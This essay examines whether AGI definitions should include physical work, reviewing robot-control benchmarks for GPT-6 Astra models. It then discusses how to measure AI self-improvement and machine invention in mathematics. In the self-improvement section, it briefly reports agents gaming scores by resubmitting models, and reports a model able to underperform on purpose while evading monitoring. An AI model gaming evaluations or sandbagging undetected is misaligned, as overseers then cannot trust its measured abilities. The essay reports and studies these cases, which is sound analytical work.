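GDPval, ORGWorld and Epoch's trial of its own jobs all test work done at a computer. A machine could pass all of them and still be unable to do a physical job such as plumbing. It would not be AGI under the three-part definition, but it could be under most recent definitions. Whether physical work has to count has become a more pressing question since September 2026, when general-purpose models turned out to be able to control robots.

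### Moravec's paradox

Researchers dropped physical work from their definitions of AGI because robotics lagged, as Science News reports. That is a poor reason to leave it out, but the term's early use doesn't oblige anyone to include it either. A better argument for including it is that dealing with the physical world may take a large part of human intelligence.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He thought evolution was the reason. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do it without noticing how hard it is, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and still takes effort. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, points out that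 the computer that beat the world chess champion needed a person to move its pieces.

If Moravec was right, tests of desk work cover the human abilities that are easiest to automate, so they make a machine seem more general than it is. Yann LeCun made a similar point in 2024, saying that any ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without training, but no robot could.

### How much paid work is physical

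The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. They used surveys in which workers describe their occupations, and ruled out occupations that depend on things like driving, handling objects or working outdoors every day.

A purely digital machine that could do all the jobs people can do from home, but no others, could not do "most" work, whether measured by jobs or by wages. It would fall four percentage points short of Benjamin Mann's threshold of 50% of money-weighted jobs.

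But this estimate is for whole jobs, and nurses also write up records and plumbers send invoices. If 8% of the pay in the remaining jobs is for this kind of work, the machine's share of wages rises to just over 50%. Dingel and Neiman also ruled out occupations in which dealing directly with the public is very important, and some of these, such as bank clerk, need little manual skill. A company could therefore claim that its digital machine did most work, and a critic could deny it using the same estimate. A definition that requires *all* jobs avoids this dispute, because more than half of them would be impossible for a digital machine.

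### A paralysed plumber

The usual argument against counting physical work is that a paralysed person is no less intelligent than anyone else. A plumber who loses the use of her arms can still tell an apprentice which valve to close. Some people have been unable to move since birth and have never learned a manual skill, yet they still have general intelligence. General intelligence therefore does not require skilled movement, and a definition that concerns only the mind can leave it out, as *A Definition of AGI* and *Levels of AGI* do.

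The argument doesn't help with the jobs condition, though, because the paralysed plumber can no longer do her old job alone. It also doesn't show that today's models lack only a body. Researchers can test that separate claim by giving a model a robot good enough for the work.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It set 18 tasks for real two-armed robots, including plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack. Expert human operators controlling the same robots succeeded every time. The best of ten AI policies, programs that turn camera images into movements, succeeded in 12.8% of trials. The robots could evidently do the work, so the AI policies failed because of how they controlled the robots.

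Each operator had more than 1,500 hours of practice, so they were not typical people, and the tasks were within the arms' abilities. In other work, poor results might be due to the hardware, since nobody could give an injection well with a clumsy enough gripper. But the method would suit a definition of AGI. The definition would require a machine to do physical work as well as a skilled person controlling the same robot, so a bad gripper would not count against the machine.

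### Coffee and model cars

In 2007 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had not been in before. Goertzel and colleagues later turned this prediction into the best-known physical test of AGI. In their test, which MIRI quotes, the robot has to identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in a cabinet.

The coffee test is hard mostly because the house is unfamiliar. A robot in a café could make excellent coffee with one machine and still fail in somebody's kitchen. A recent simulated test includes pouring water from a kettle through a coffee dripper, with at most 5% spilled, but the robot is given the kettle and told what to do with it, so the task doesn't test whether it could manage in an unfamiliar kitchen.

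A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first general AI system has a harder physical requirement. The system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people. It must also pass a two-hour Turing test, an exam in many subjects and a programming test. The system can use whatever actuators it needs, so the assembly task tests its ability to control machinery rather than the quality of the machinery. One demonstration is enough.

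Language models now do so well at exams and programming that assembling the model car is probably among the hardest parts left. The closest task in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), is assembling IKEA furniture. In February, they placed it at an "early research stage". In the best demonstration they found, a robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing.

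### General models at the controls

Language models at first planned robots' tasks but did not control their movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts how Google researchers used one in 2022 to break a chore into steps, such as "obtain a rag", which other software then carried out. A year later they trained a model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could produce the movements itself. GPT-6 Astra can specify where the gripper should go without any such specialised model. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and by the fifth attempt the painting was good.

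A model can also control a robot by writing a program. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The model writes code that calls ready-made functions, for example to find an object in the camera image or close the gripper.
2. The robot, or a simulation of it, runs the code.
3. The model looks at images from before and after each movement to find out what went wrong.
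4. It corrects the code, tries again and saves what works for later tasks.

If the gripper misses a coffee pot, for example, the model may trace the error to code that aimed at the middle of the pot instead of the handle. In one system, recording each run and keeping a library of working routines raised the success rate from 14% to 62%.

Programmers work this way too, but they can usually check a correction in seconds with existing tests. A robot has to try the task again, and someone has to judge the result. The best of 13 automatic judges that Li and colleagues mention had a balanced accuracy of only 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

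Several groups tested GPT-6 Astra on robots soon after its release. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks it above 40 publicly available robot policies on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, which nobody had trained it to do. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 trials, some on real robots. *RoboARCade* (2026) gives results for 22 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) compares the two models in simulation, and *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports a comparison the company XDOF made on real robots.

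| Test | Robots | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboUniverse-10K* | Simulated, one or two arms | 54.6% | 85.8% |
| *RoboARCade* | Simulated | 48–50% | Not tested |
| RoboDojo | Simulated, two arms | 22–27% | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real | 40% | Not tested |
| XDOF's Ember-0 | Real, two arms | 19.6% | 41.2% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In both tests that included the two models, the success rate rose by more than half in about two months. XDOF repeated each of its 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts, but it still failed more often than it succeeded.

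### Knowing what to do and doing it

Zhou and colleagues also sorted their simulated tasks by what they required. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of trials that depended on understanding the task, such as completing an equation with the right symbol, but in only 36% of those that depended on precision, such as plugging in a charger. The model often identified where the plug should go but could not line it up.

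These results give some support to people who regard physical work as separate from intelligence. However, some of the failures had little to do with precision. In one trial the model had to put a bowl in a drawer, but it opened the drawer first and blocked its own way to the bowl. A paralysed person watching would have foreseen the problem. A test of general intelligence should include the ability to foresee the consequences of an action, even if it leaves out tasks like plugging in chargers.

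The type of hand also affected the results. On a benchmark that uses simulated hands with fingers instead of simple grippers, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19% of trials, while a policy trained on robot data succeeded in 60.5%. The hands could therefore do much more than the model achieved with them, as with the real robots in RoboDojo.

Newer models are still far worse than LeCun's ten-year-old at household chores. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. It had five practice attempts at each task, then ten scored attempts for which it could keep only its notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But all the models together put only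 five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry in the washing machine.

### The Playground index

These are results from single tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index. The company, which evaluates robot-control models, gives each one a rating similar to a chess player's:

odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400)

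GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051, and π0, the best model of October 2024, has about 1250. A difference of about 800 points means the odds that GPT-6.2 Astra outscores π0 are about 100 to 1. For two years, the leading model's odds against π0 doubled about every five months, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks.

The odds show which model does better but don't measure how well either does. A model that completes 3% of tasks may reliably outscore one that completes 1%, though neither would be useful in a kitchen. Playground therefore also reports the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks, this share rose from 25% to 43% in three months, after rising from 17% to 25% over the previous year. This is slower than the rise in the odds but still very fast.

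On the hardest tasks of a leading benchmark with real robots, the best language model succeeded in only one attempt in ten. Counting the failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model fees, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. At that rate, even a model that never failed would cost $230 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot.

Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasts another year, the best model will finish nine in ten of these tasks, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months is a short time on which to base a year's forecast, and the two forecasts differ so much that neither is much use for planning.

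The index also provides evidence on whether physical skill comes with general ability. Across 21 language models, those better at coding are mostly better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and 362 points higher when the prediction also includes a general intelligence index. Gemini 4 Carbon is far better at coding than its predecessor but only 70 points better with robots. Playground suspects that some companies now train their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. Either way, a tester can't tell how well a model handles objects from how well it writes software.

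### Robots already in commercial use

Some physical work no longer needs a person. Waymo has carried paying passengers in cars without drivers since 2020. Rivière and Denain found that robots were delivering food in several cities, moving goods around warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure. Amazon's robot arm Vulcan picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time. The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed.

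These machines do physical work well, but they aren't general. A driverless car, for example, can't carry the shopping into the house. So requiring physical work makes a definition of AGI harder to meet only if the definition requires many kinds of it. In all these successes, the robot either avoids touching things, as a car does, or handles them in a place that its owner has arranged to suit it.

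Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is getting robots to cope with new places and objects, which they call transfer. A robot can complete a demonstration without this ability. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as hanging up a shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. But the company had trained its robot on most of these tasks individually, with up to nine hours of data for each, and nobody showed that it could open a different door. The robot succeeded only about 52% of the time on average.

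The same review found that robots could fold laundry and tidy up in homes they had never seen, so transfer is possible. The review predates GPT-6 Astra, which is better at adapting to new scenes than at precise movement, so precision may have replaced adaptation as the main obstacle.

### Plumbing and nursing

A plumber's work combines many of the things that robots still do badly. The house is unfamiliar, the pipe is in a cramped cupboard, the fitting may be 50 years old, and a mistake can flood the kitchen. The closest task in Rivière and Denain is connecting the cables inside a computer case, which they chose because the space is tight and hard to see into. No robot had attempted the whole task. The best model also fails at more than half of XDOF's much simpler tasks, so it is safe to say that no current model could replace a plumber. It is much harder to predict how long that will remain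 true, because the success rate on those tasks doubled in two months.

A digital model could help with plenty of nursing work, such as keeping records and explaining a treatment. The physical part is harder than anything in these tests, because patients move, feel pain and sometimes fall. According to Williams, GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds to think about its next movement, so it could not catch someone who slipped. Safety is also a problem. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that trials on a real robot had to be stopped because the model's actions were unsafe, even though the robot was not touching a patient.

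None of these tests involves a leaking pipe or a human body, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a model could do either job. A direct test of nursing would have the model control a robot on a ward, then have a skilled nurse control the same robot there. Without that comparison, if the robot failed to turn a patient over, it would be unclear whether the model or the robot's hands caused the failure.

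## Whether self-improvement can be measured

Testing for AGI requires measuring how much better the next system is because of work that machines did. This ought to be easier than measuring how well a machine does nursing, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers, at a few companies that can log every experiment and every line of code. But the logs mostly show how much activity there is, rather than how much it improves the next system.

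### Code, agents and experiments

The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is a familiar measure, but it can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and the rest choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the same research would take 70% as long, so the laboratory would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The share can also rise without AI taking over any of the work people do. If people keep writing 1,000 lines a day and agents add 9,000 lines of charts and throwaway scripts that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share rises from zero to 90%.

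OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how it uses AI in its own research, gives no such share and calls the amount of code "hard to interpret". It gives the agents' working time instead. In mid-August 2026, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had worked less than the people. This measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug.

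OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But they had more computing power too, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The rate of human intervention is more informative. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced, though this may understate their role in planning, since a decision to abandon a project can fit into one sentence. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so by its own account the company has not reached recursive self-improvement.

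Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Planners would first have to decide what the 50% is a share of, because a laboratory could automate half its code-writing or half its working hours long before it automates half its decisions.

### Impressions of speed

OpenAI also reports that many of its staff have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it doesn't put a number on this. Outside users have had similar impressions. After a month of building software with GPT-6 Astra, Latent.Space concluded that OpenAI had clearly trained a model that could automate much of its own AI engineering. But the testers had used it on their own projects rather than OpenAI's, and people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them even with work they know well.

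The best-known evidence of this is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers do 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers had an average of five years' experience with the software, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

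Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is no evidence about the models of late 2026. But the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust staff estimates.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools, but could not get a reliable result. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low (METR, 2026). Suppose AI cuts working time by 50% for five programmers and by 5% for another five. The average saving is 27.5%, but if the first five don't take part, the measured saving is only 5%.

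Some posts nevertheless reported that the second trial had found an 18% gain, a misreading that *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. METR thought that AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

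Even a trial without these problems would measure only how quickly programmers finish tasks. It would not show whether the tasks were worth doing, or whether a laboratory full of such programmers would produce a better model sooner.

### Research that a program can score

Another approach is to give machines a whole research problem and score what they produce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this with ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, the procedure was roughly as follows:

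1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code and rejected any method that copied a stronger model or used the test data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

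A new method's score was the proportion by which it reduced the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour. A method scored zero if it noticeably damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, and the researchers were paid $150.

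But the researchers got one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also ran a fairer comparison, in which some agents started from a researcher's idea, others chose their own, and both groups could keep improving their methods. The two groups did about equally well.

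This suggests that the agents did not need a researcher to tell them where to start. They still depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research, the sycophancy score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

Another experiment came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the version trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the model that Anthropic released after full training. That is impressive for only 2,400 training examples. But the data improved the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and people had already chosen the behaviours,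 built the audit and trained the early version.

All these problems came with a score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when no program can score the work, automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor machines notice. A laboratory might then record many wrong results as successes.

### Choosing what to research

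When an experiment takes half an hour, agents can try 150 ideas and keep the best. If each experiment took a week, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks to try them all, so choosing which to try first would matter much more. Researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste".

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models judge research proposals as researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident in their scores and the scores clearly differed. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77%.

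Tossing a coin for each pair would give a score of 60% or better about one time in 26, so the best of several models might reach that score by luck. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with researchers, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions.

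A defender of the models could object that this test only measures agreement with researchers, whose estimated agreement with each other was just 53% before they discussed the proposals. A machine with better judgement than theirs would also get a low score.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing models' research proposals with papers published later, in 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. The models found the topics and methods that researchers took up, but rarely the specific approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that these were not generally good ideas that people had missed.

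In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper, proposed five experiments that needed few resources and predicted how each would turn out. Their predictions were better than guessing from how often such experiments succeed. But there was no evidence that the experiment an agent chose as its best was better than the one it wrote down first. Current models are evidently much better at carrying out research than at deciding which research to do.

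### When progress speeds itself up

These tests measure what machines can do at one time. Good's intelligence explosion depends on what happens over many generations, and a simple growth model, of a kind that economists use for research in general, shows what it would take:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^c

- A is capability, in a unit that can keep doubling, such as how much research a given set of chips can do. A benchmark percentage won't work, because a model that scores 60% can't double its score.
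- dA/dt is how much capability increases per unit of time.
- R is research effort, whether by people or machines.
- b is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage gain. If b is 1, the percentage gain halves each time capability doubles.
- c is how much extra effort helps. If c is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If c is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.

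While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does it, R rises with A. In the simplest case the two are equal, and each doubling of capability takes 2^(b−c) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up only if c is greater than b. With b equal to 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the later ones would go like this:

| Doubling | c = 1.2 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
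| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |

Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last in the first case and about 15% more in the second. If the trend in the first case continued, capability would become infinite in a little under eight years, so the model must break down before then. Setting b to 1 is only for convenience. Progress would also speed up if b were 0.5 and c were 0.6.

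The machines do all the research in both columns, so both show recursive self-improvement, but only the first leads to an explosion. The second is enough under the three-part definition as worded, but someone who accepts that definition should say whether it should be.

A measured speed-up doesn't show which case applies. Suppose AI triples each researcher's output and then stops getting better at research. The rate of progress jumps once, and further increases depend on hiring again. This could meet Anthropic's threshold of twice the usual rate of progress without leading to an explosion.

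Nobody has measured b and c well for today's AI research. The ratio between them is easier to estimate than either one. If capability and research effort have both been growing at steady percentage rates, then

c ÷ b = log(yearly growth factor of A) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of R)

In Anthropic's example, the efficiency of algorithms triples every year. If research effort doubles every year, the ratio is about 1.6, and automated research would speed up. If research effort quadruples, the ratio is about 0.8, and automated research would slow down. A laboratory's staff might well double in a year in which its computing power for experiments quadruples, so the forecast can depend entirely on whether staff or computing power counts as research effort.

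### Chips and experiments

Research needs both, and AI that does the thinking doesn't automatically supply the chips. The model can allow for this by splitting R into research labour L and computing power for experiments E:

R = L^s × E^(1−s)

Here s is how much labour matters relative to experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1. If L rises with A but the number of chips is fixed, progress speeds up only if c × s is greater than b. With s at 0.5 and the same values that produced an explosion before (c at 1.2 and b at 1), each doubling takes about 32% longer than the last.

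People who expect an intelligence explosion have two good replies. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Better researchers also learn more from each experiment, though the results on research taste give little reason to expect current models to do so.

OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. It already seems scarce. When security rules restricted work on Astra-class models in August 2026, the computing power used for one kind of training on them fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

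Time is also a limit, because even a cleverer researcher has to wait for long tests to finish. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that finding them reliably may take many long runs.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare what people and machines achieve from the same starting point. For example, researchers without AI, researchers with AI, and AI alone might each have six months to build a successor to the same model. The organisers would have to hold four things fixed.

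- The computing budget. Otherwise the team with the most chips would probably win, however good its ideas were.
- Human hours. The AI team may need people to approve risky steps, but one hint from an expert could save it a month. The organisers should cap these hours and keep a record of everything people tell the machines.
- The starting model. Early improvements to a poor model are easier to find than late improvements to a good one.
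- The measure of the successor. A new model gets hundreds of scores, and a company that chose among them afterwards could always find some that had risen.

The teams should not see the questions in advance either. Of the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The measure also needs to be broad, or a team could raise the score in ways that make the model worse at everything else. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement about experiments, sensibly has experts do each task first to set a baseline, then freezes the task.

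Chojecki adds a useful control, a frozen copy of the original system that takes the same tests before and after the attempt at self-improvement. Suppose the new system's score rises from 60 to 72, while the frozen copy's rises from 60 to 65 because a website used in the test has become easier to navigate. The real improvement would be 7 points.

Suppose the researchers alone gain 10 points, the researchers with AI gain 18, and AI alone gains 9. The gain of 18 shows that AI is a very good tool, but the evidence of self-improvement is the gain of 9, because AI nearly matched the researchers without their help. The successor that AI built alone would then have to do the next round to show whether the improvement is recursive. If it gained another 9 points, the process might continue for some time, whereas a gain of 1 would mean that the machine could improve itself but not for long.

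In later rounds the machines should also have no access to new papers by people. Otherwise they might keep improving only because human researchers elsewhere supplied ideas.

The test would have its own weaknesses. METR's experience suggests that it would be hard to recruit good researchers for the team working without AI. Luck affects the outcome of a single run, but repeating a six-month project ten times would be extremely expensive. The AI could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

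### What outsiders can and cannot test

Only a leading laboratory could run this test on the most capable models, because outsiders don't have the unreleased models, the software that trains them, the records of who did what, or enough chips. Sarma and colleagues think the laboratories are best placed to track how far AI has automated their research, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be "far less reliable". But a laboratory that publishes such figures may help its competitors or attract regulators, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies agree on common measures, perhaps with the government's help.

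OpenAI says the law should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. For now, companies assess this progress themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI had released that did. The announcement is fairly credible because reaching the threshold brings stricter safeguards, so a company has little to gain from claiming it falsely. A claim that a model had not reached a threshold would deserve more suspicion.

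Outsiders can run a small version of the experiment, because Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, and anyone can download the small models they retrained. A university could afford the $960 for five agents working 48 hours at $4 an hour each, plus the graphics processors. It could also give human researchers as many attempts as the agents, which would remove the main weakness of the original comparison. But the experiment would test models thousands of times cheaper to train than the leading ones, and an improvement that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Chen and colleagues checked their improvements only on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original ones.

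## Whether an invention can be measured and credited to a machine

When agents retrained small models, a program scored the results, showing within about half an hour whether an idea had worked. No program can score inventions this way. To decide whether a machine has invented something, a tester has to find out whether the result is correct, new and important, and who should get credit for it.

A result can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If a calculator multiplies two random 50-digit numbers, the answer is correct and probably new, but nobody needs it. A chatbot's account of how penicillin works may be correct and important, but it isn't new. If a machine finds a drug after a chemist has told it which ten compounds to try, most of the credit for the discovery belongs to the chemist.

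### Proofs that a computer can check

The clearest evidence of machine invention comes from mathematics, because correctness is easiest to settle there. A person or a machine can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step, however long or obscure the proof is. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 20 months.

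People still have to read the theorem, because a machine can prove something weaker than what its makers announce. This happened with Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five experts examined OpenAI's proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as an exact mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. Douglas and colleagues explained in an earlier statement that much of the committee's work was to check that the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones.

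### How new the results of 2026 were

A checked proof may still contain little that is new. The results of 2026 differ a good deal in this respect.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and innovative because it used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

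The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network takes about n³ steps, where n is the number of points. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and most experts believed nobody ever would. A draft from about 2024, reproduced in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), offers little support for this belief beyond the many failed attempts and the writer's opinion.

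*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that this belief was wrong by presenting methods for 3SUM and APSP with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The paper states that Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm behind them. The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product matter. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a fast way to compute all the entries, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The new algorithm skips those of Coppersmith's operations that contribute only to unwanted entries, so it takes fewer steps than the full product has entries.

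Other researchers had already shown how to translate 3SUM and the shortest-route problem into the table problem, intending this as evidence that the table problem was hard. When it turned out to be easier than they thought, the same translations gave faster methods for those two problems as well.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to owe less to known techniques. The conjecture concerns puzzles such as colouring 1,000 shops under rules that each link two shops, so that any colour for one permits exactly one colour for the other. If all the rules are compatible, the puzzle is easy, because choosing one shop's colour determines the colours of all the shops linked to it. It is much harder when a few rules conflict. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colours, distinguishing puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from those in which at most 1% can is as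 hard as solving the notoriously difficult problems called NP-hard.

OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026, including a proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards such a proof for years. In messages she sent that evening, quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz noted that this was neither the long code nor the short code, both familiar in her field. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and thought a more natural code might work too.

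This was a first impression, and Aaronson wrote the next day that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. But few people were better placed than Moshkovitz to recognise an old idea. People also still had ideas of their own. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof.

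The novelty of the Yang–Mills proof is harder to judge because the committee found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction depends on. Readers can't tell which parts are new until someone traces that work.

Boden distinguishes between combining ideas, exploring within accepted rules and transforming the rules, which gives a rough way to compare these results. The table also includes AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves with record "rank", a measure of how rich a curve's rational solutions are.

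| Result | Who posed the problem | Main ingredient | Kind of creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős, 1946 | Ideas from a distant part of mathematics | Combining |
| 3SUM and shortest routes | Computer scientists, over several decades | Techniques from 1981 and 1982, altered | Exploring |
| Unique games | Khot, 2002 | An unfamiliar code | Exploring, possibly transforming |
| Yang–Mills theory | Mathematicians and physicists | A construction based on earlier work | Unclear until someone traces that work |
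| Elliptic-curve records | Number theorists | A technique from 2006 | Exploring |

None of these is clearly a transformation. The new code could become one if it lets researchers ask questions they could not have asked before, but finding out may take years. Boden's kinds describe how an idea arises, though, not how hard it is to find. Thousands of people could have altered Coppersmith's method at any time since 1982, but nobody found a change that solved 3SUM.

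### Important and useless

The 3SUM result also shows how hard it can be to say whether an invention matters. The method saves too little for any programmer to use it. For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves about 1% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

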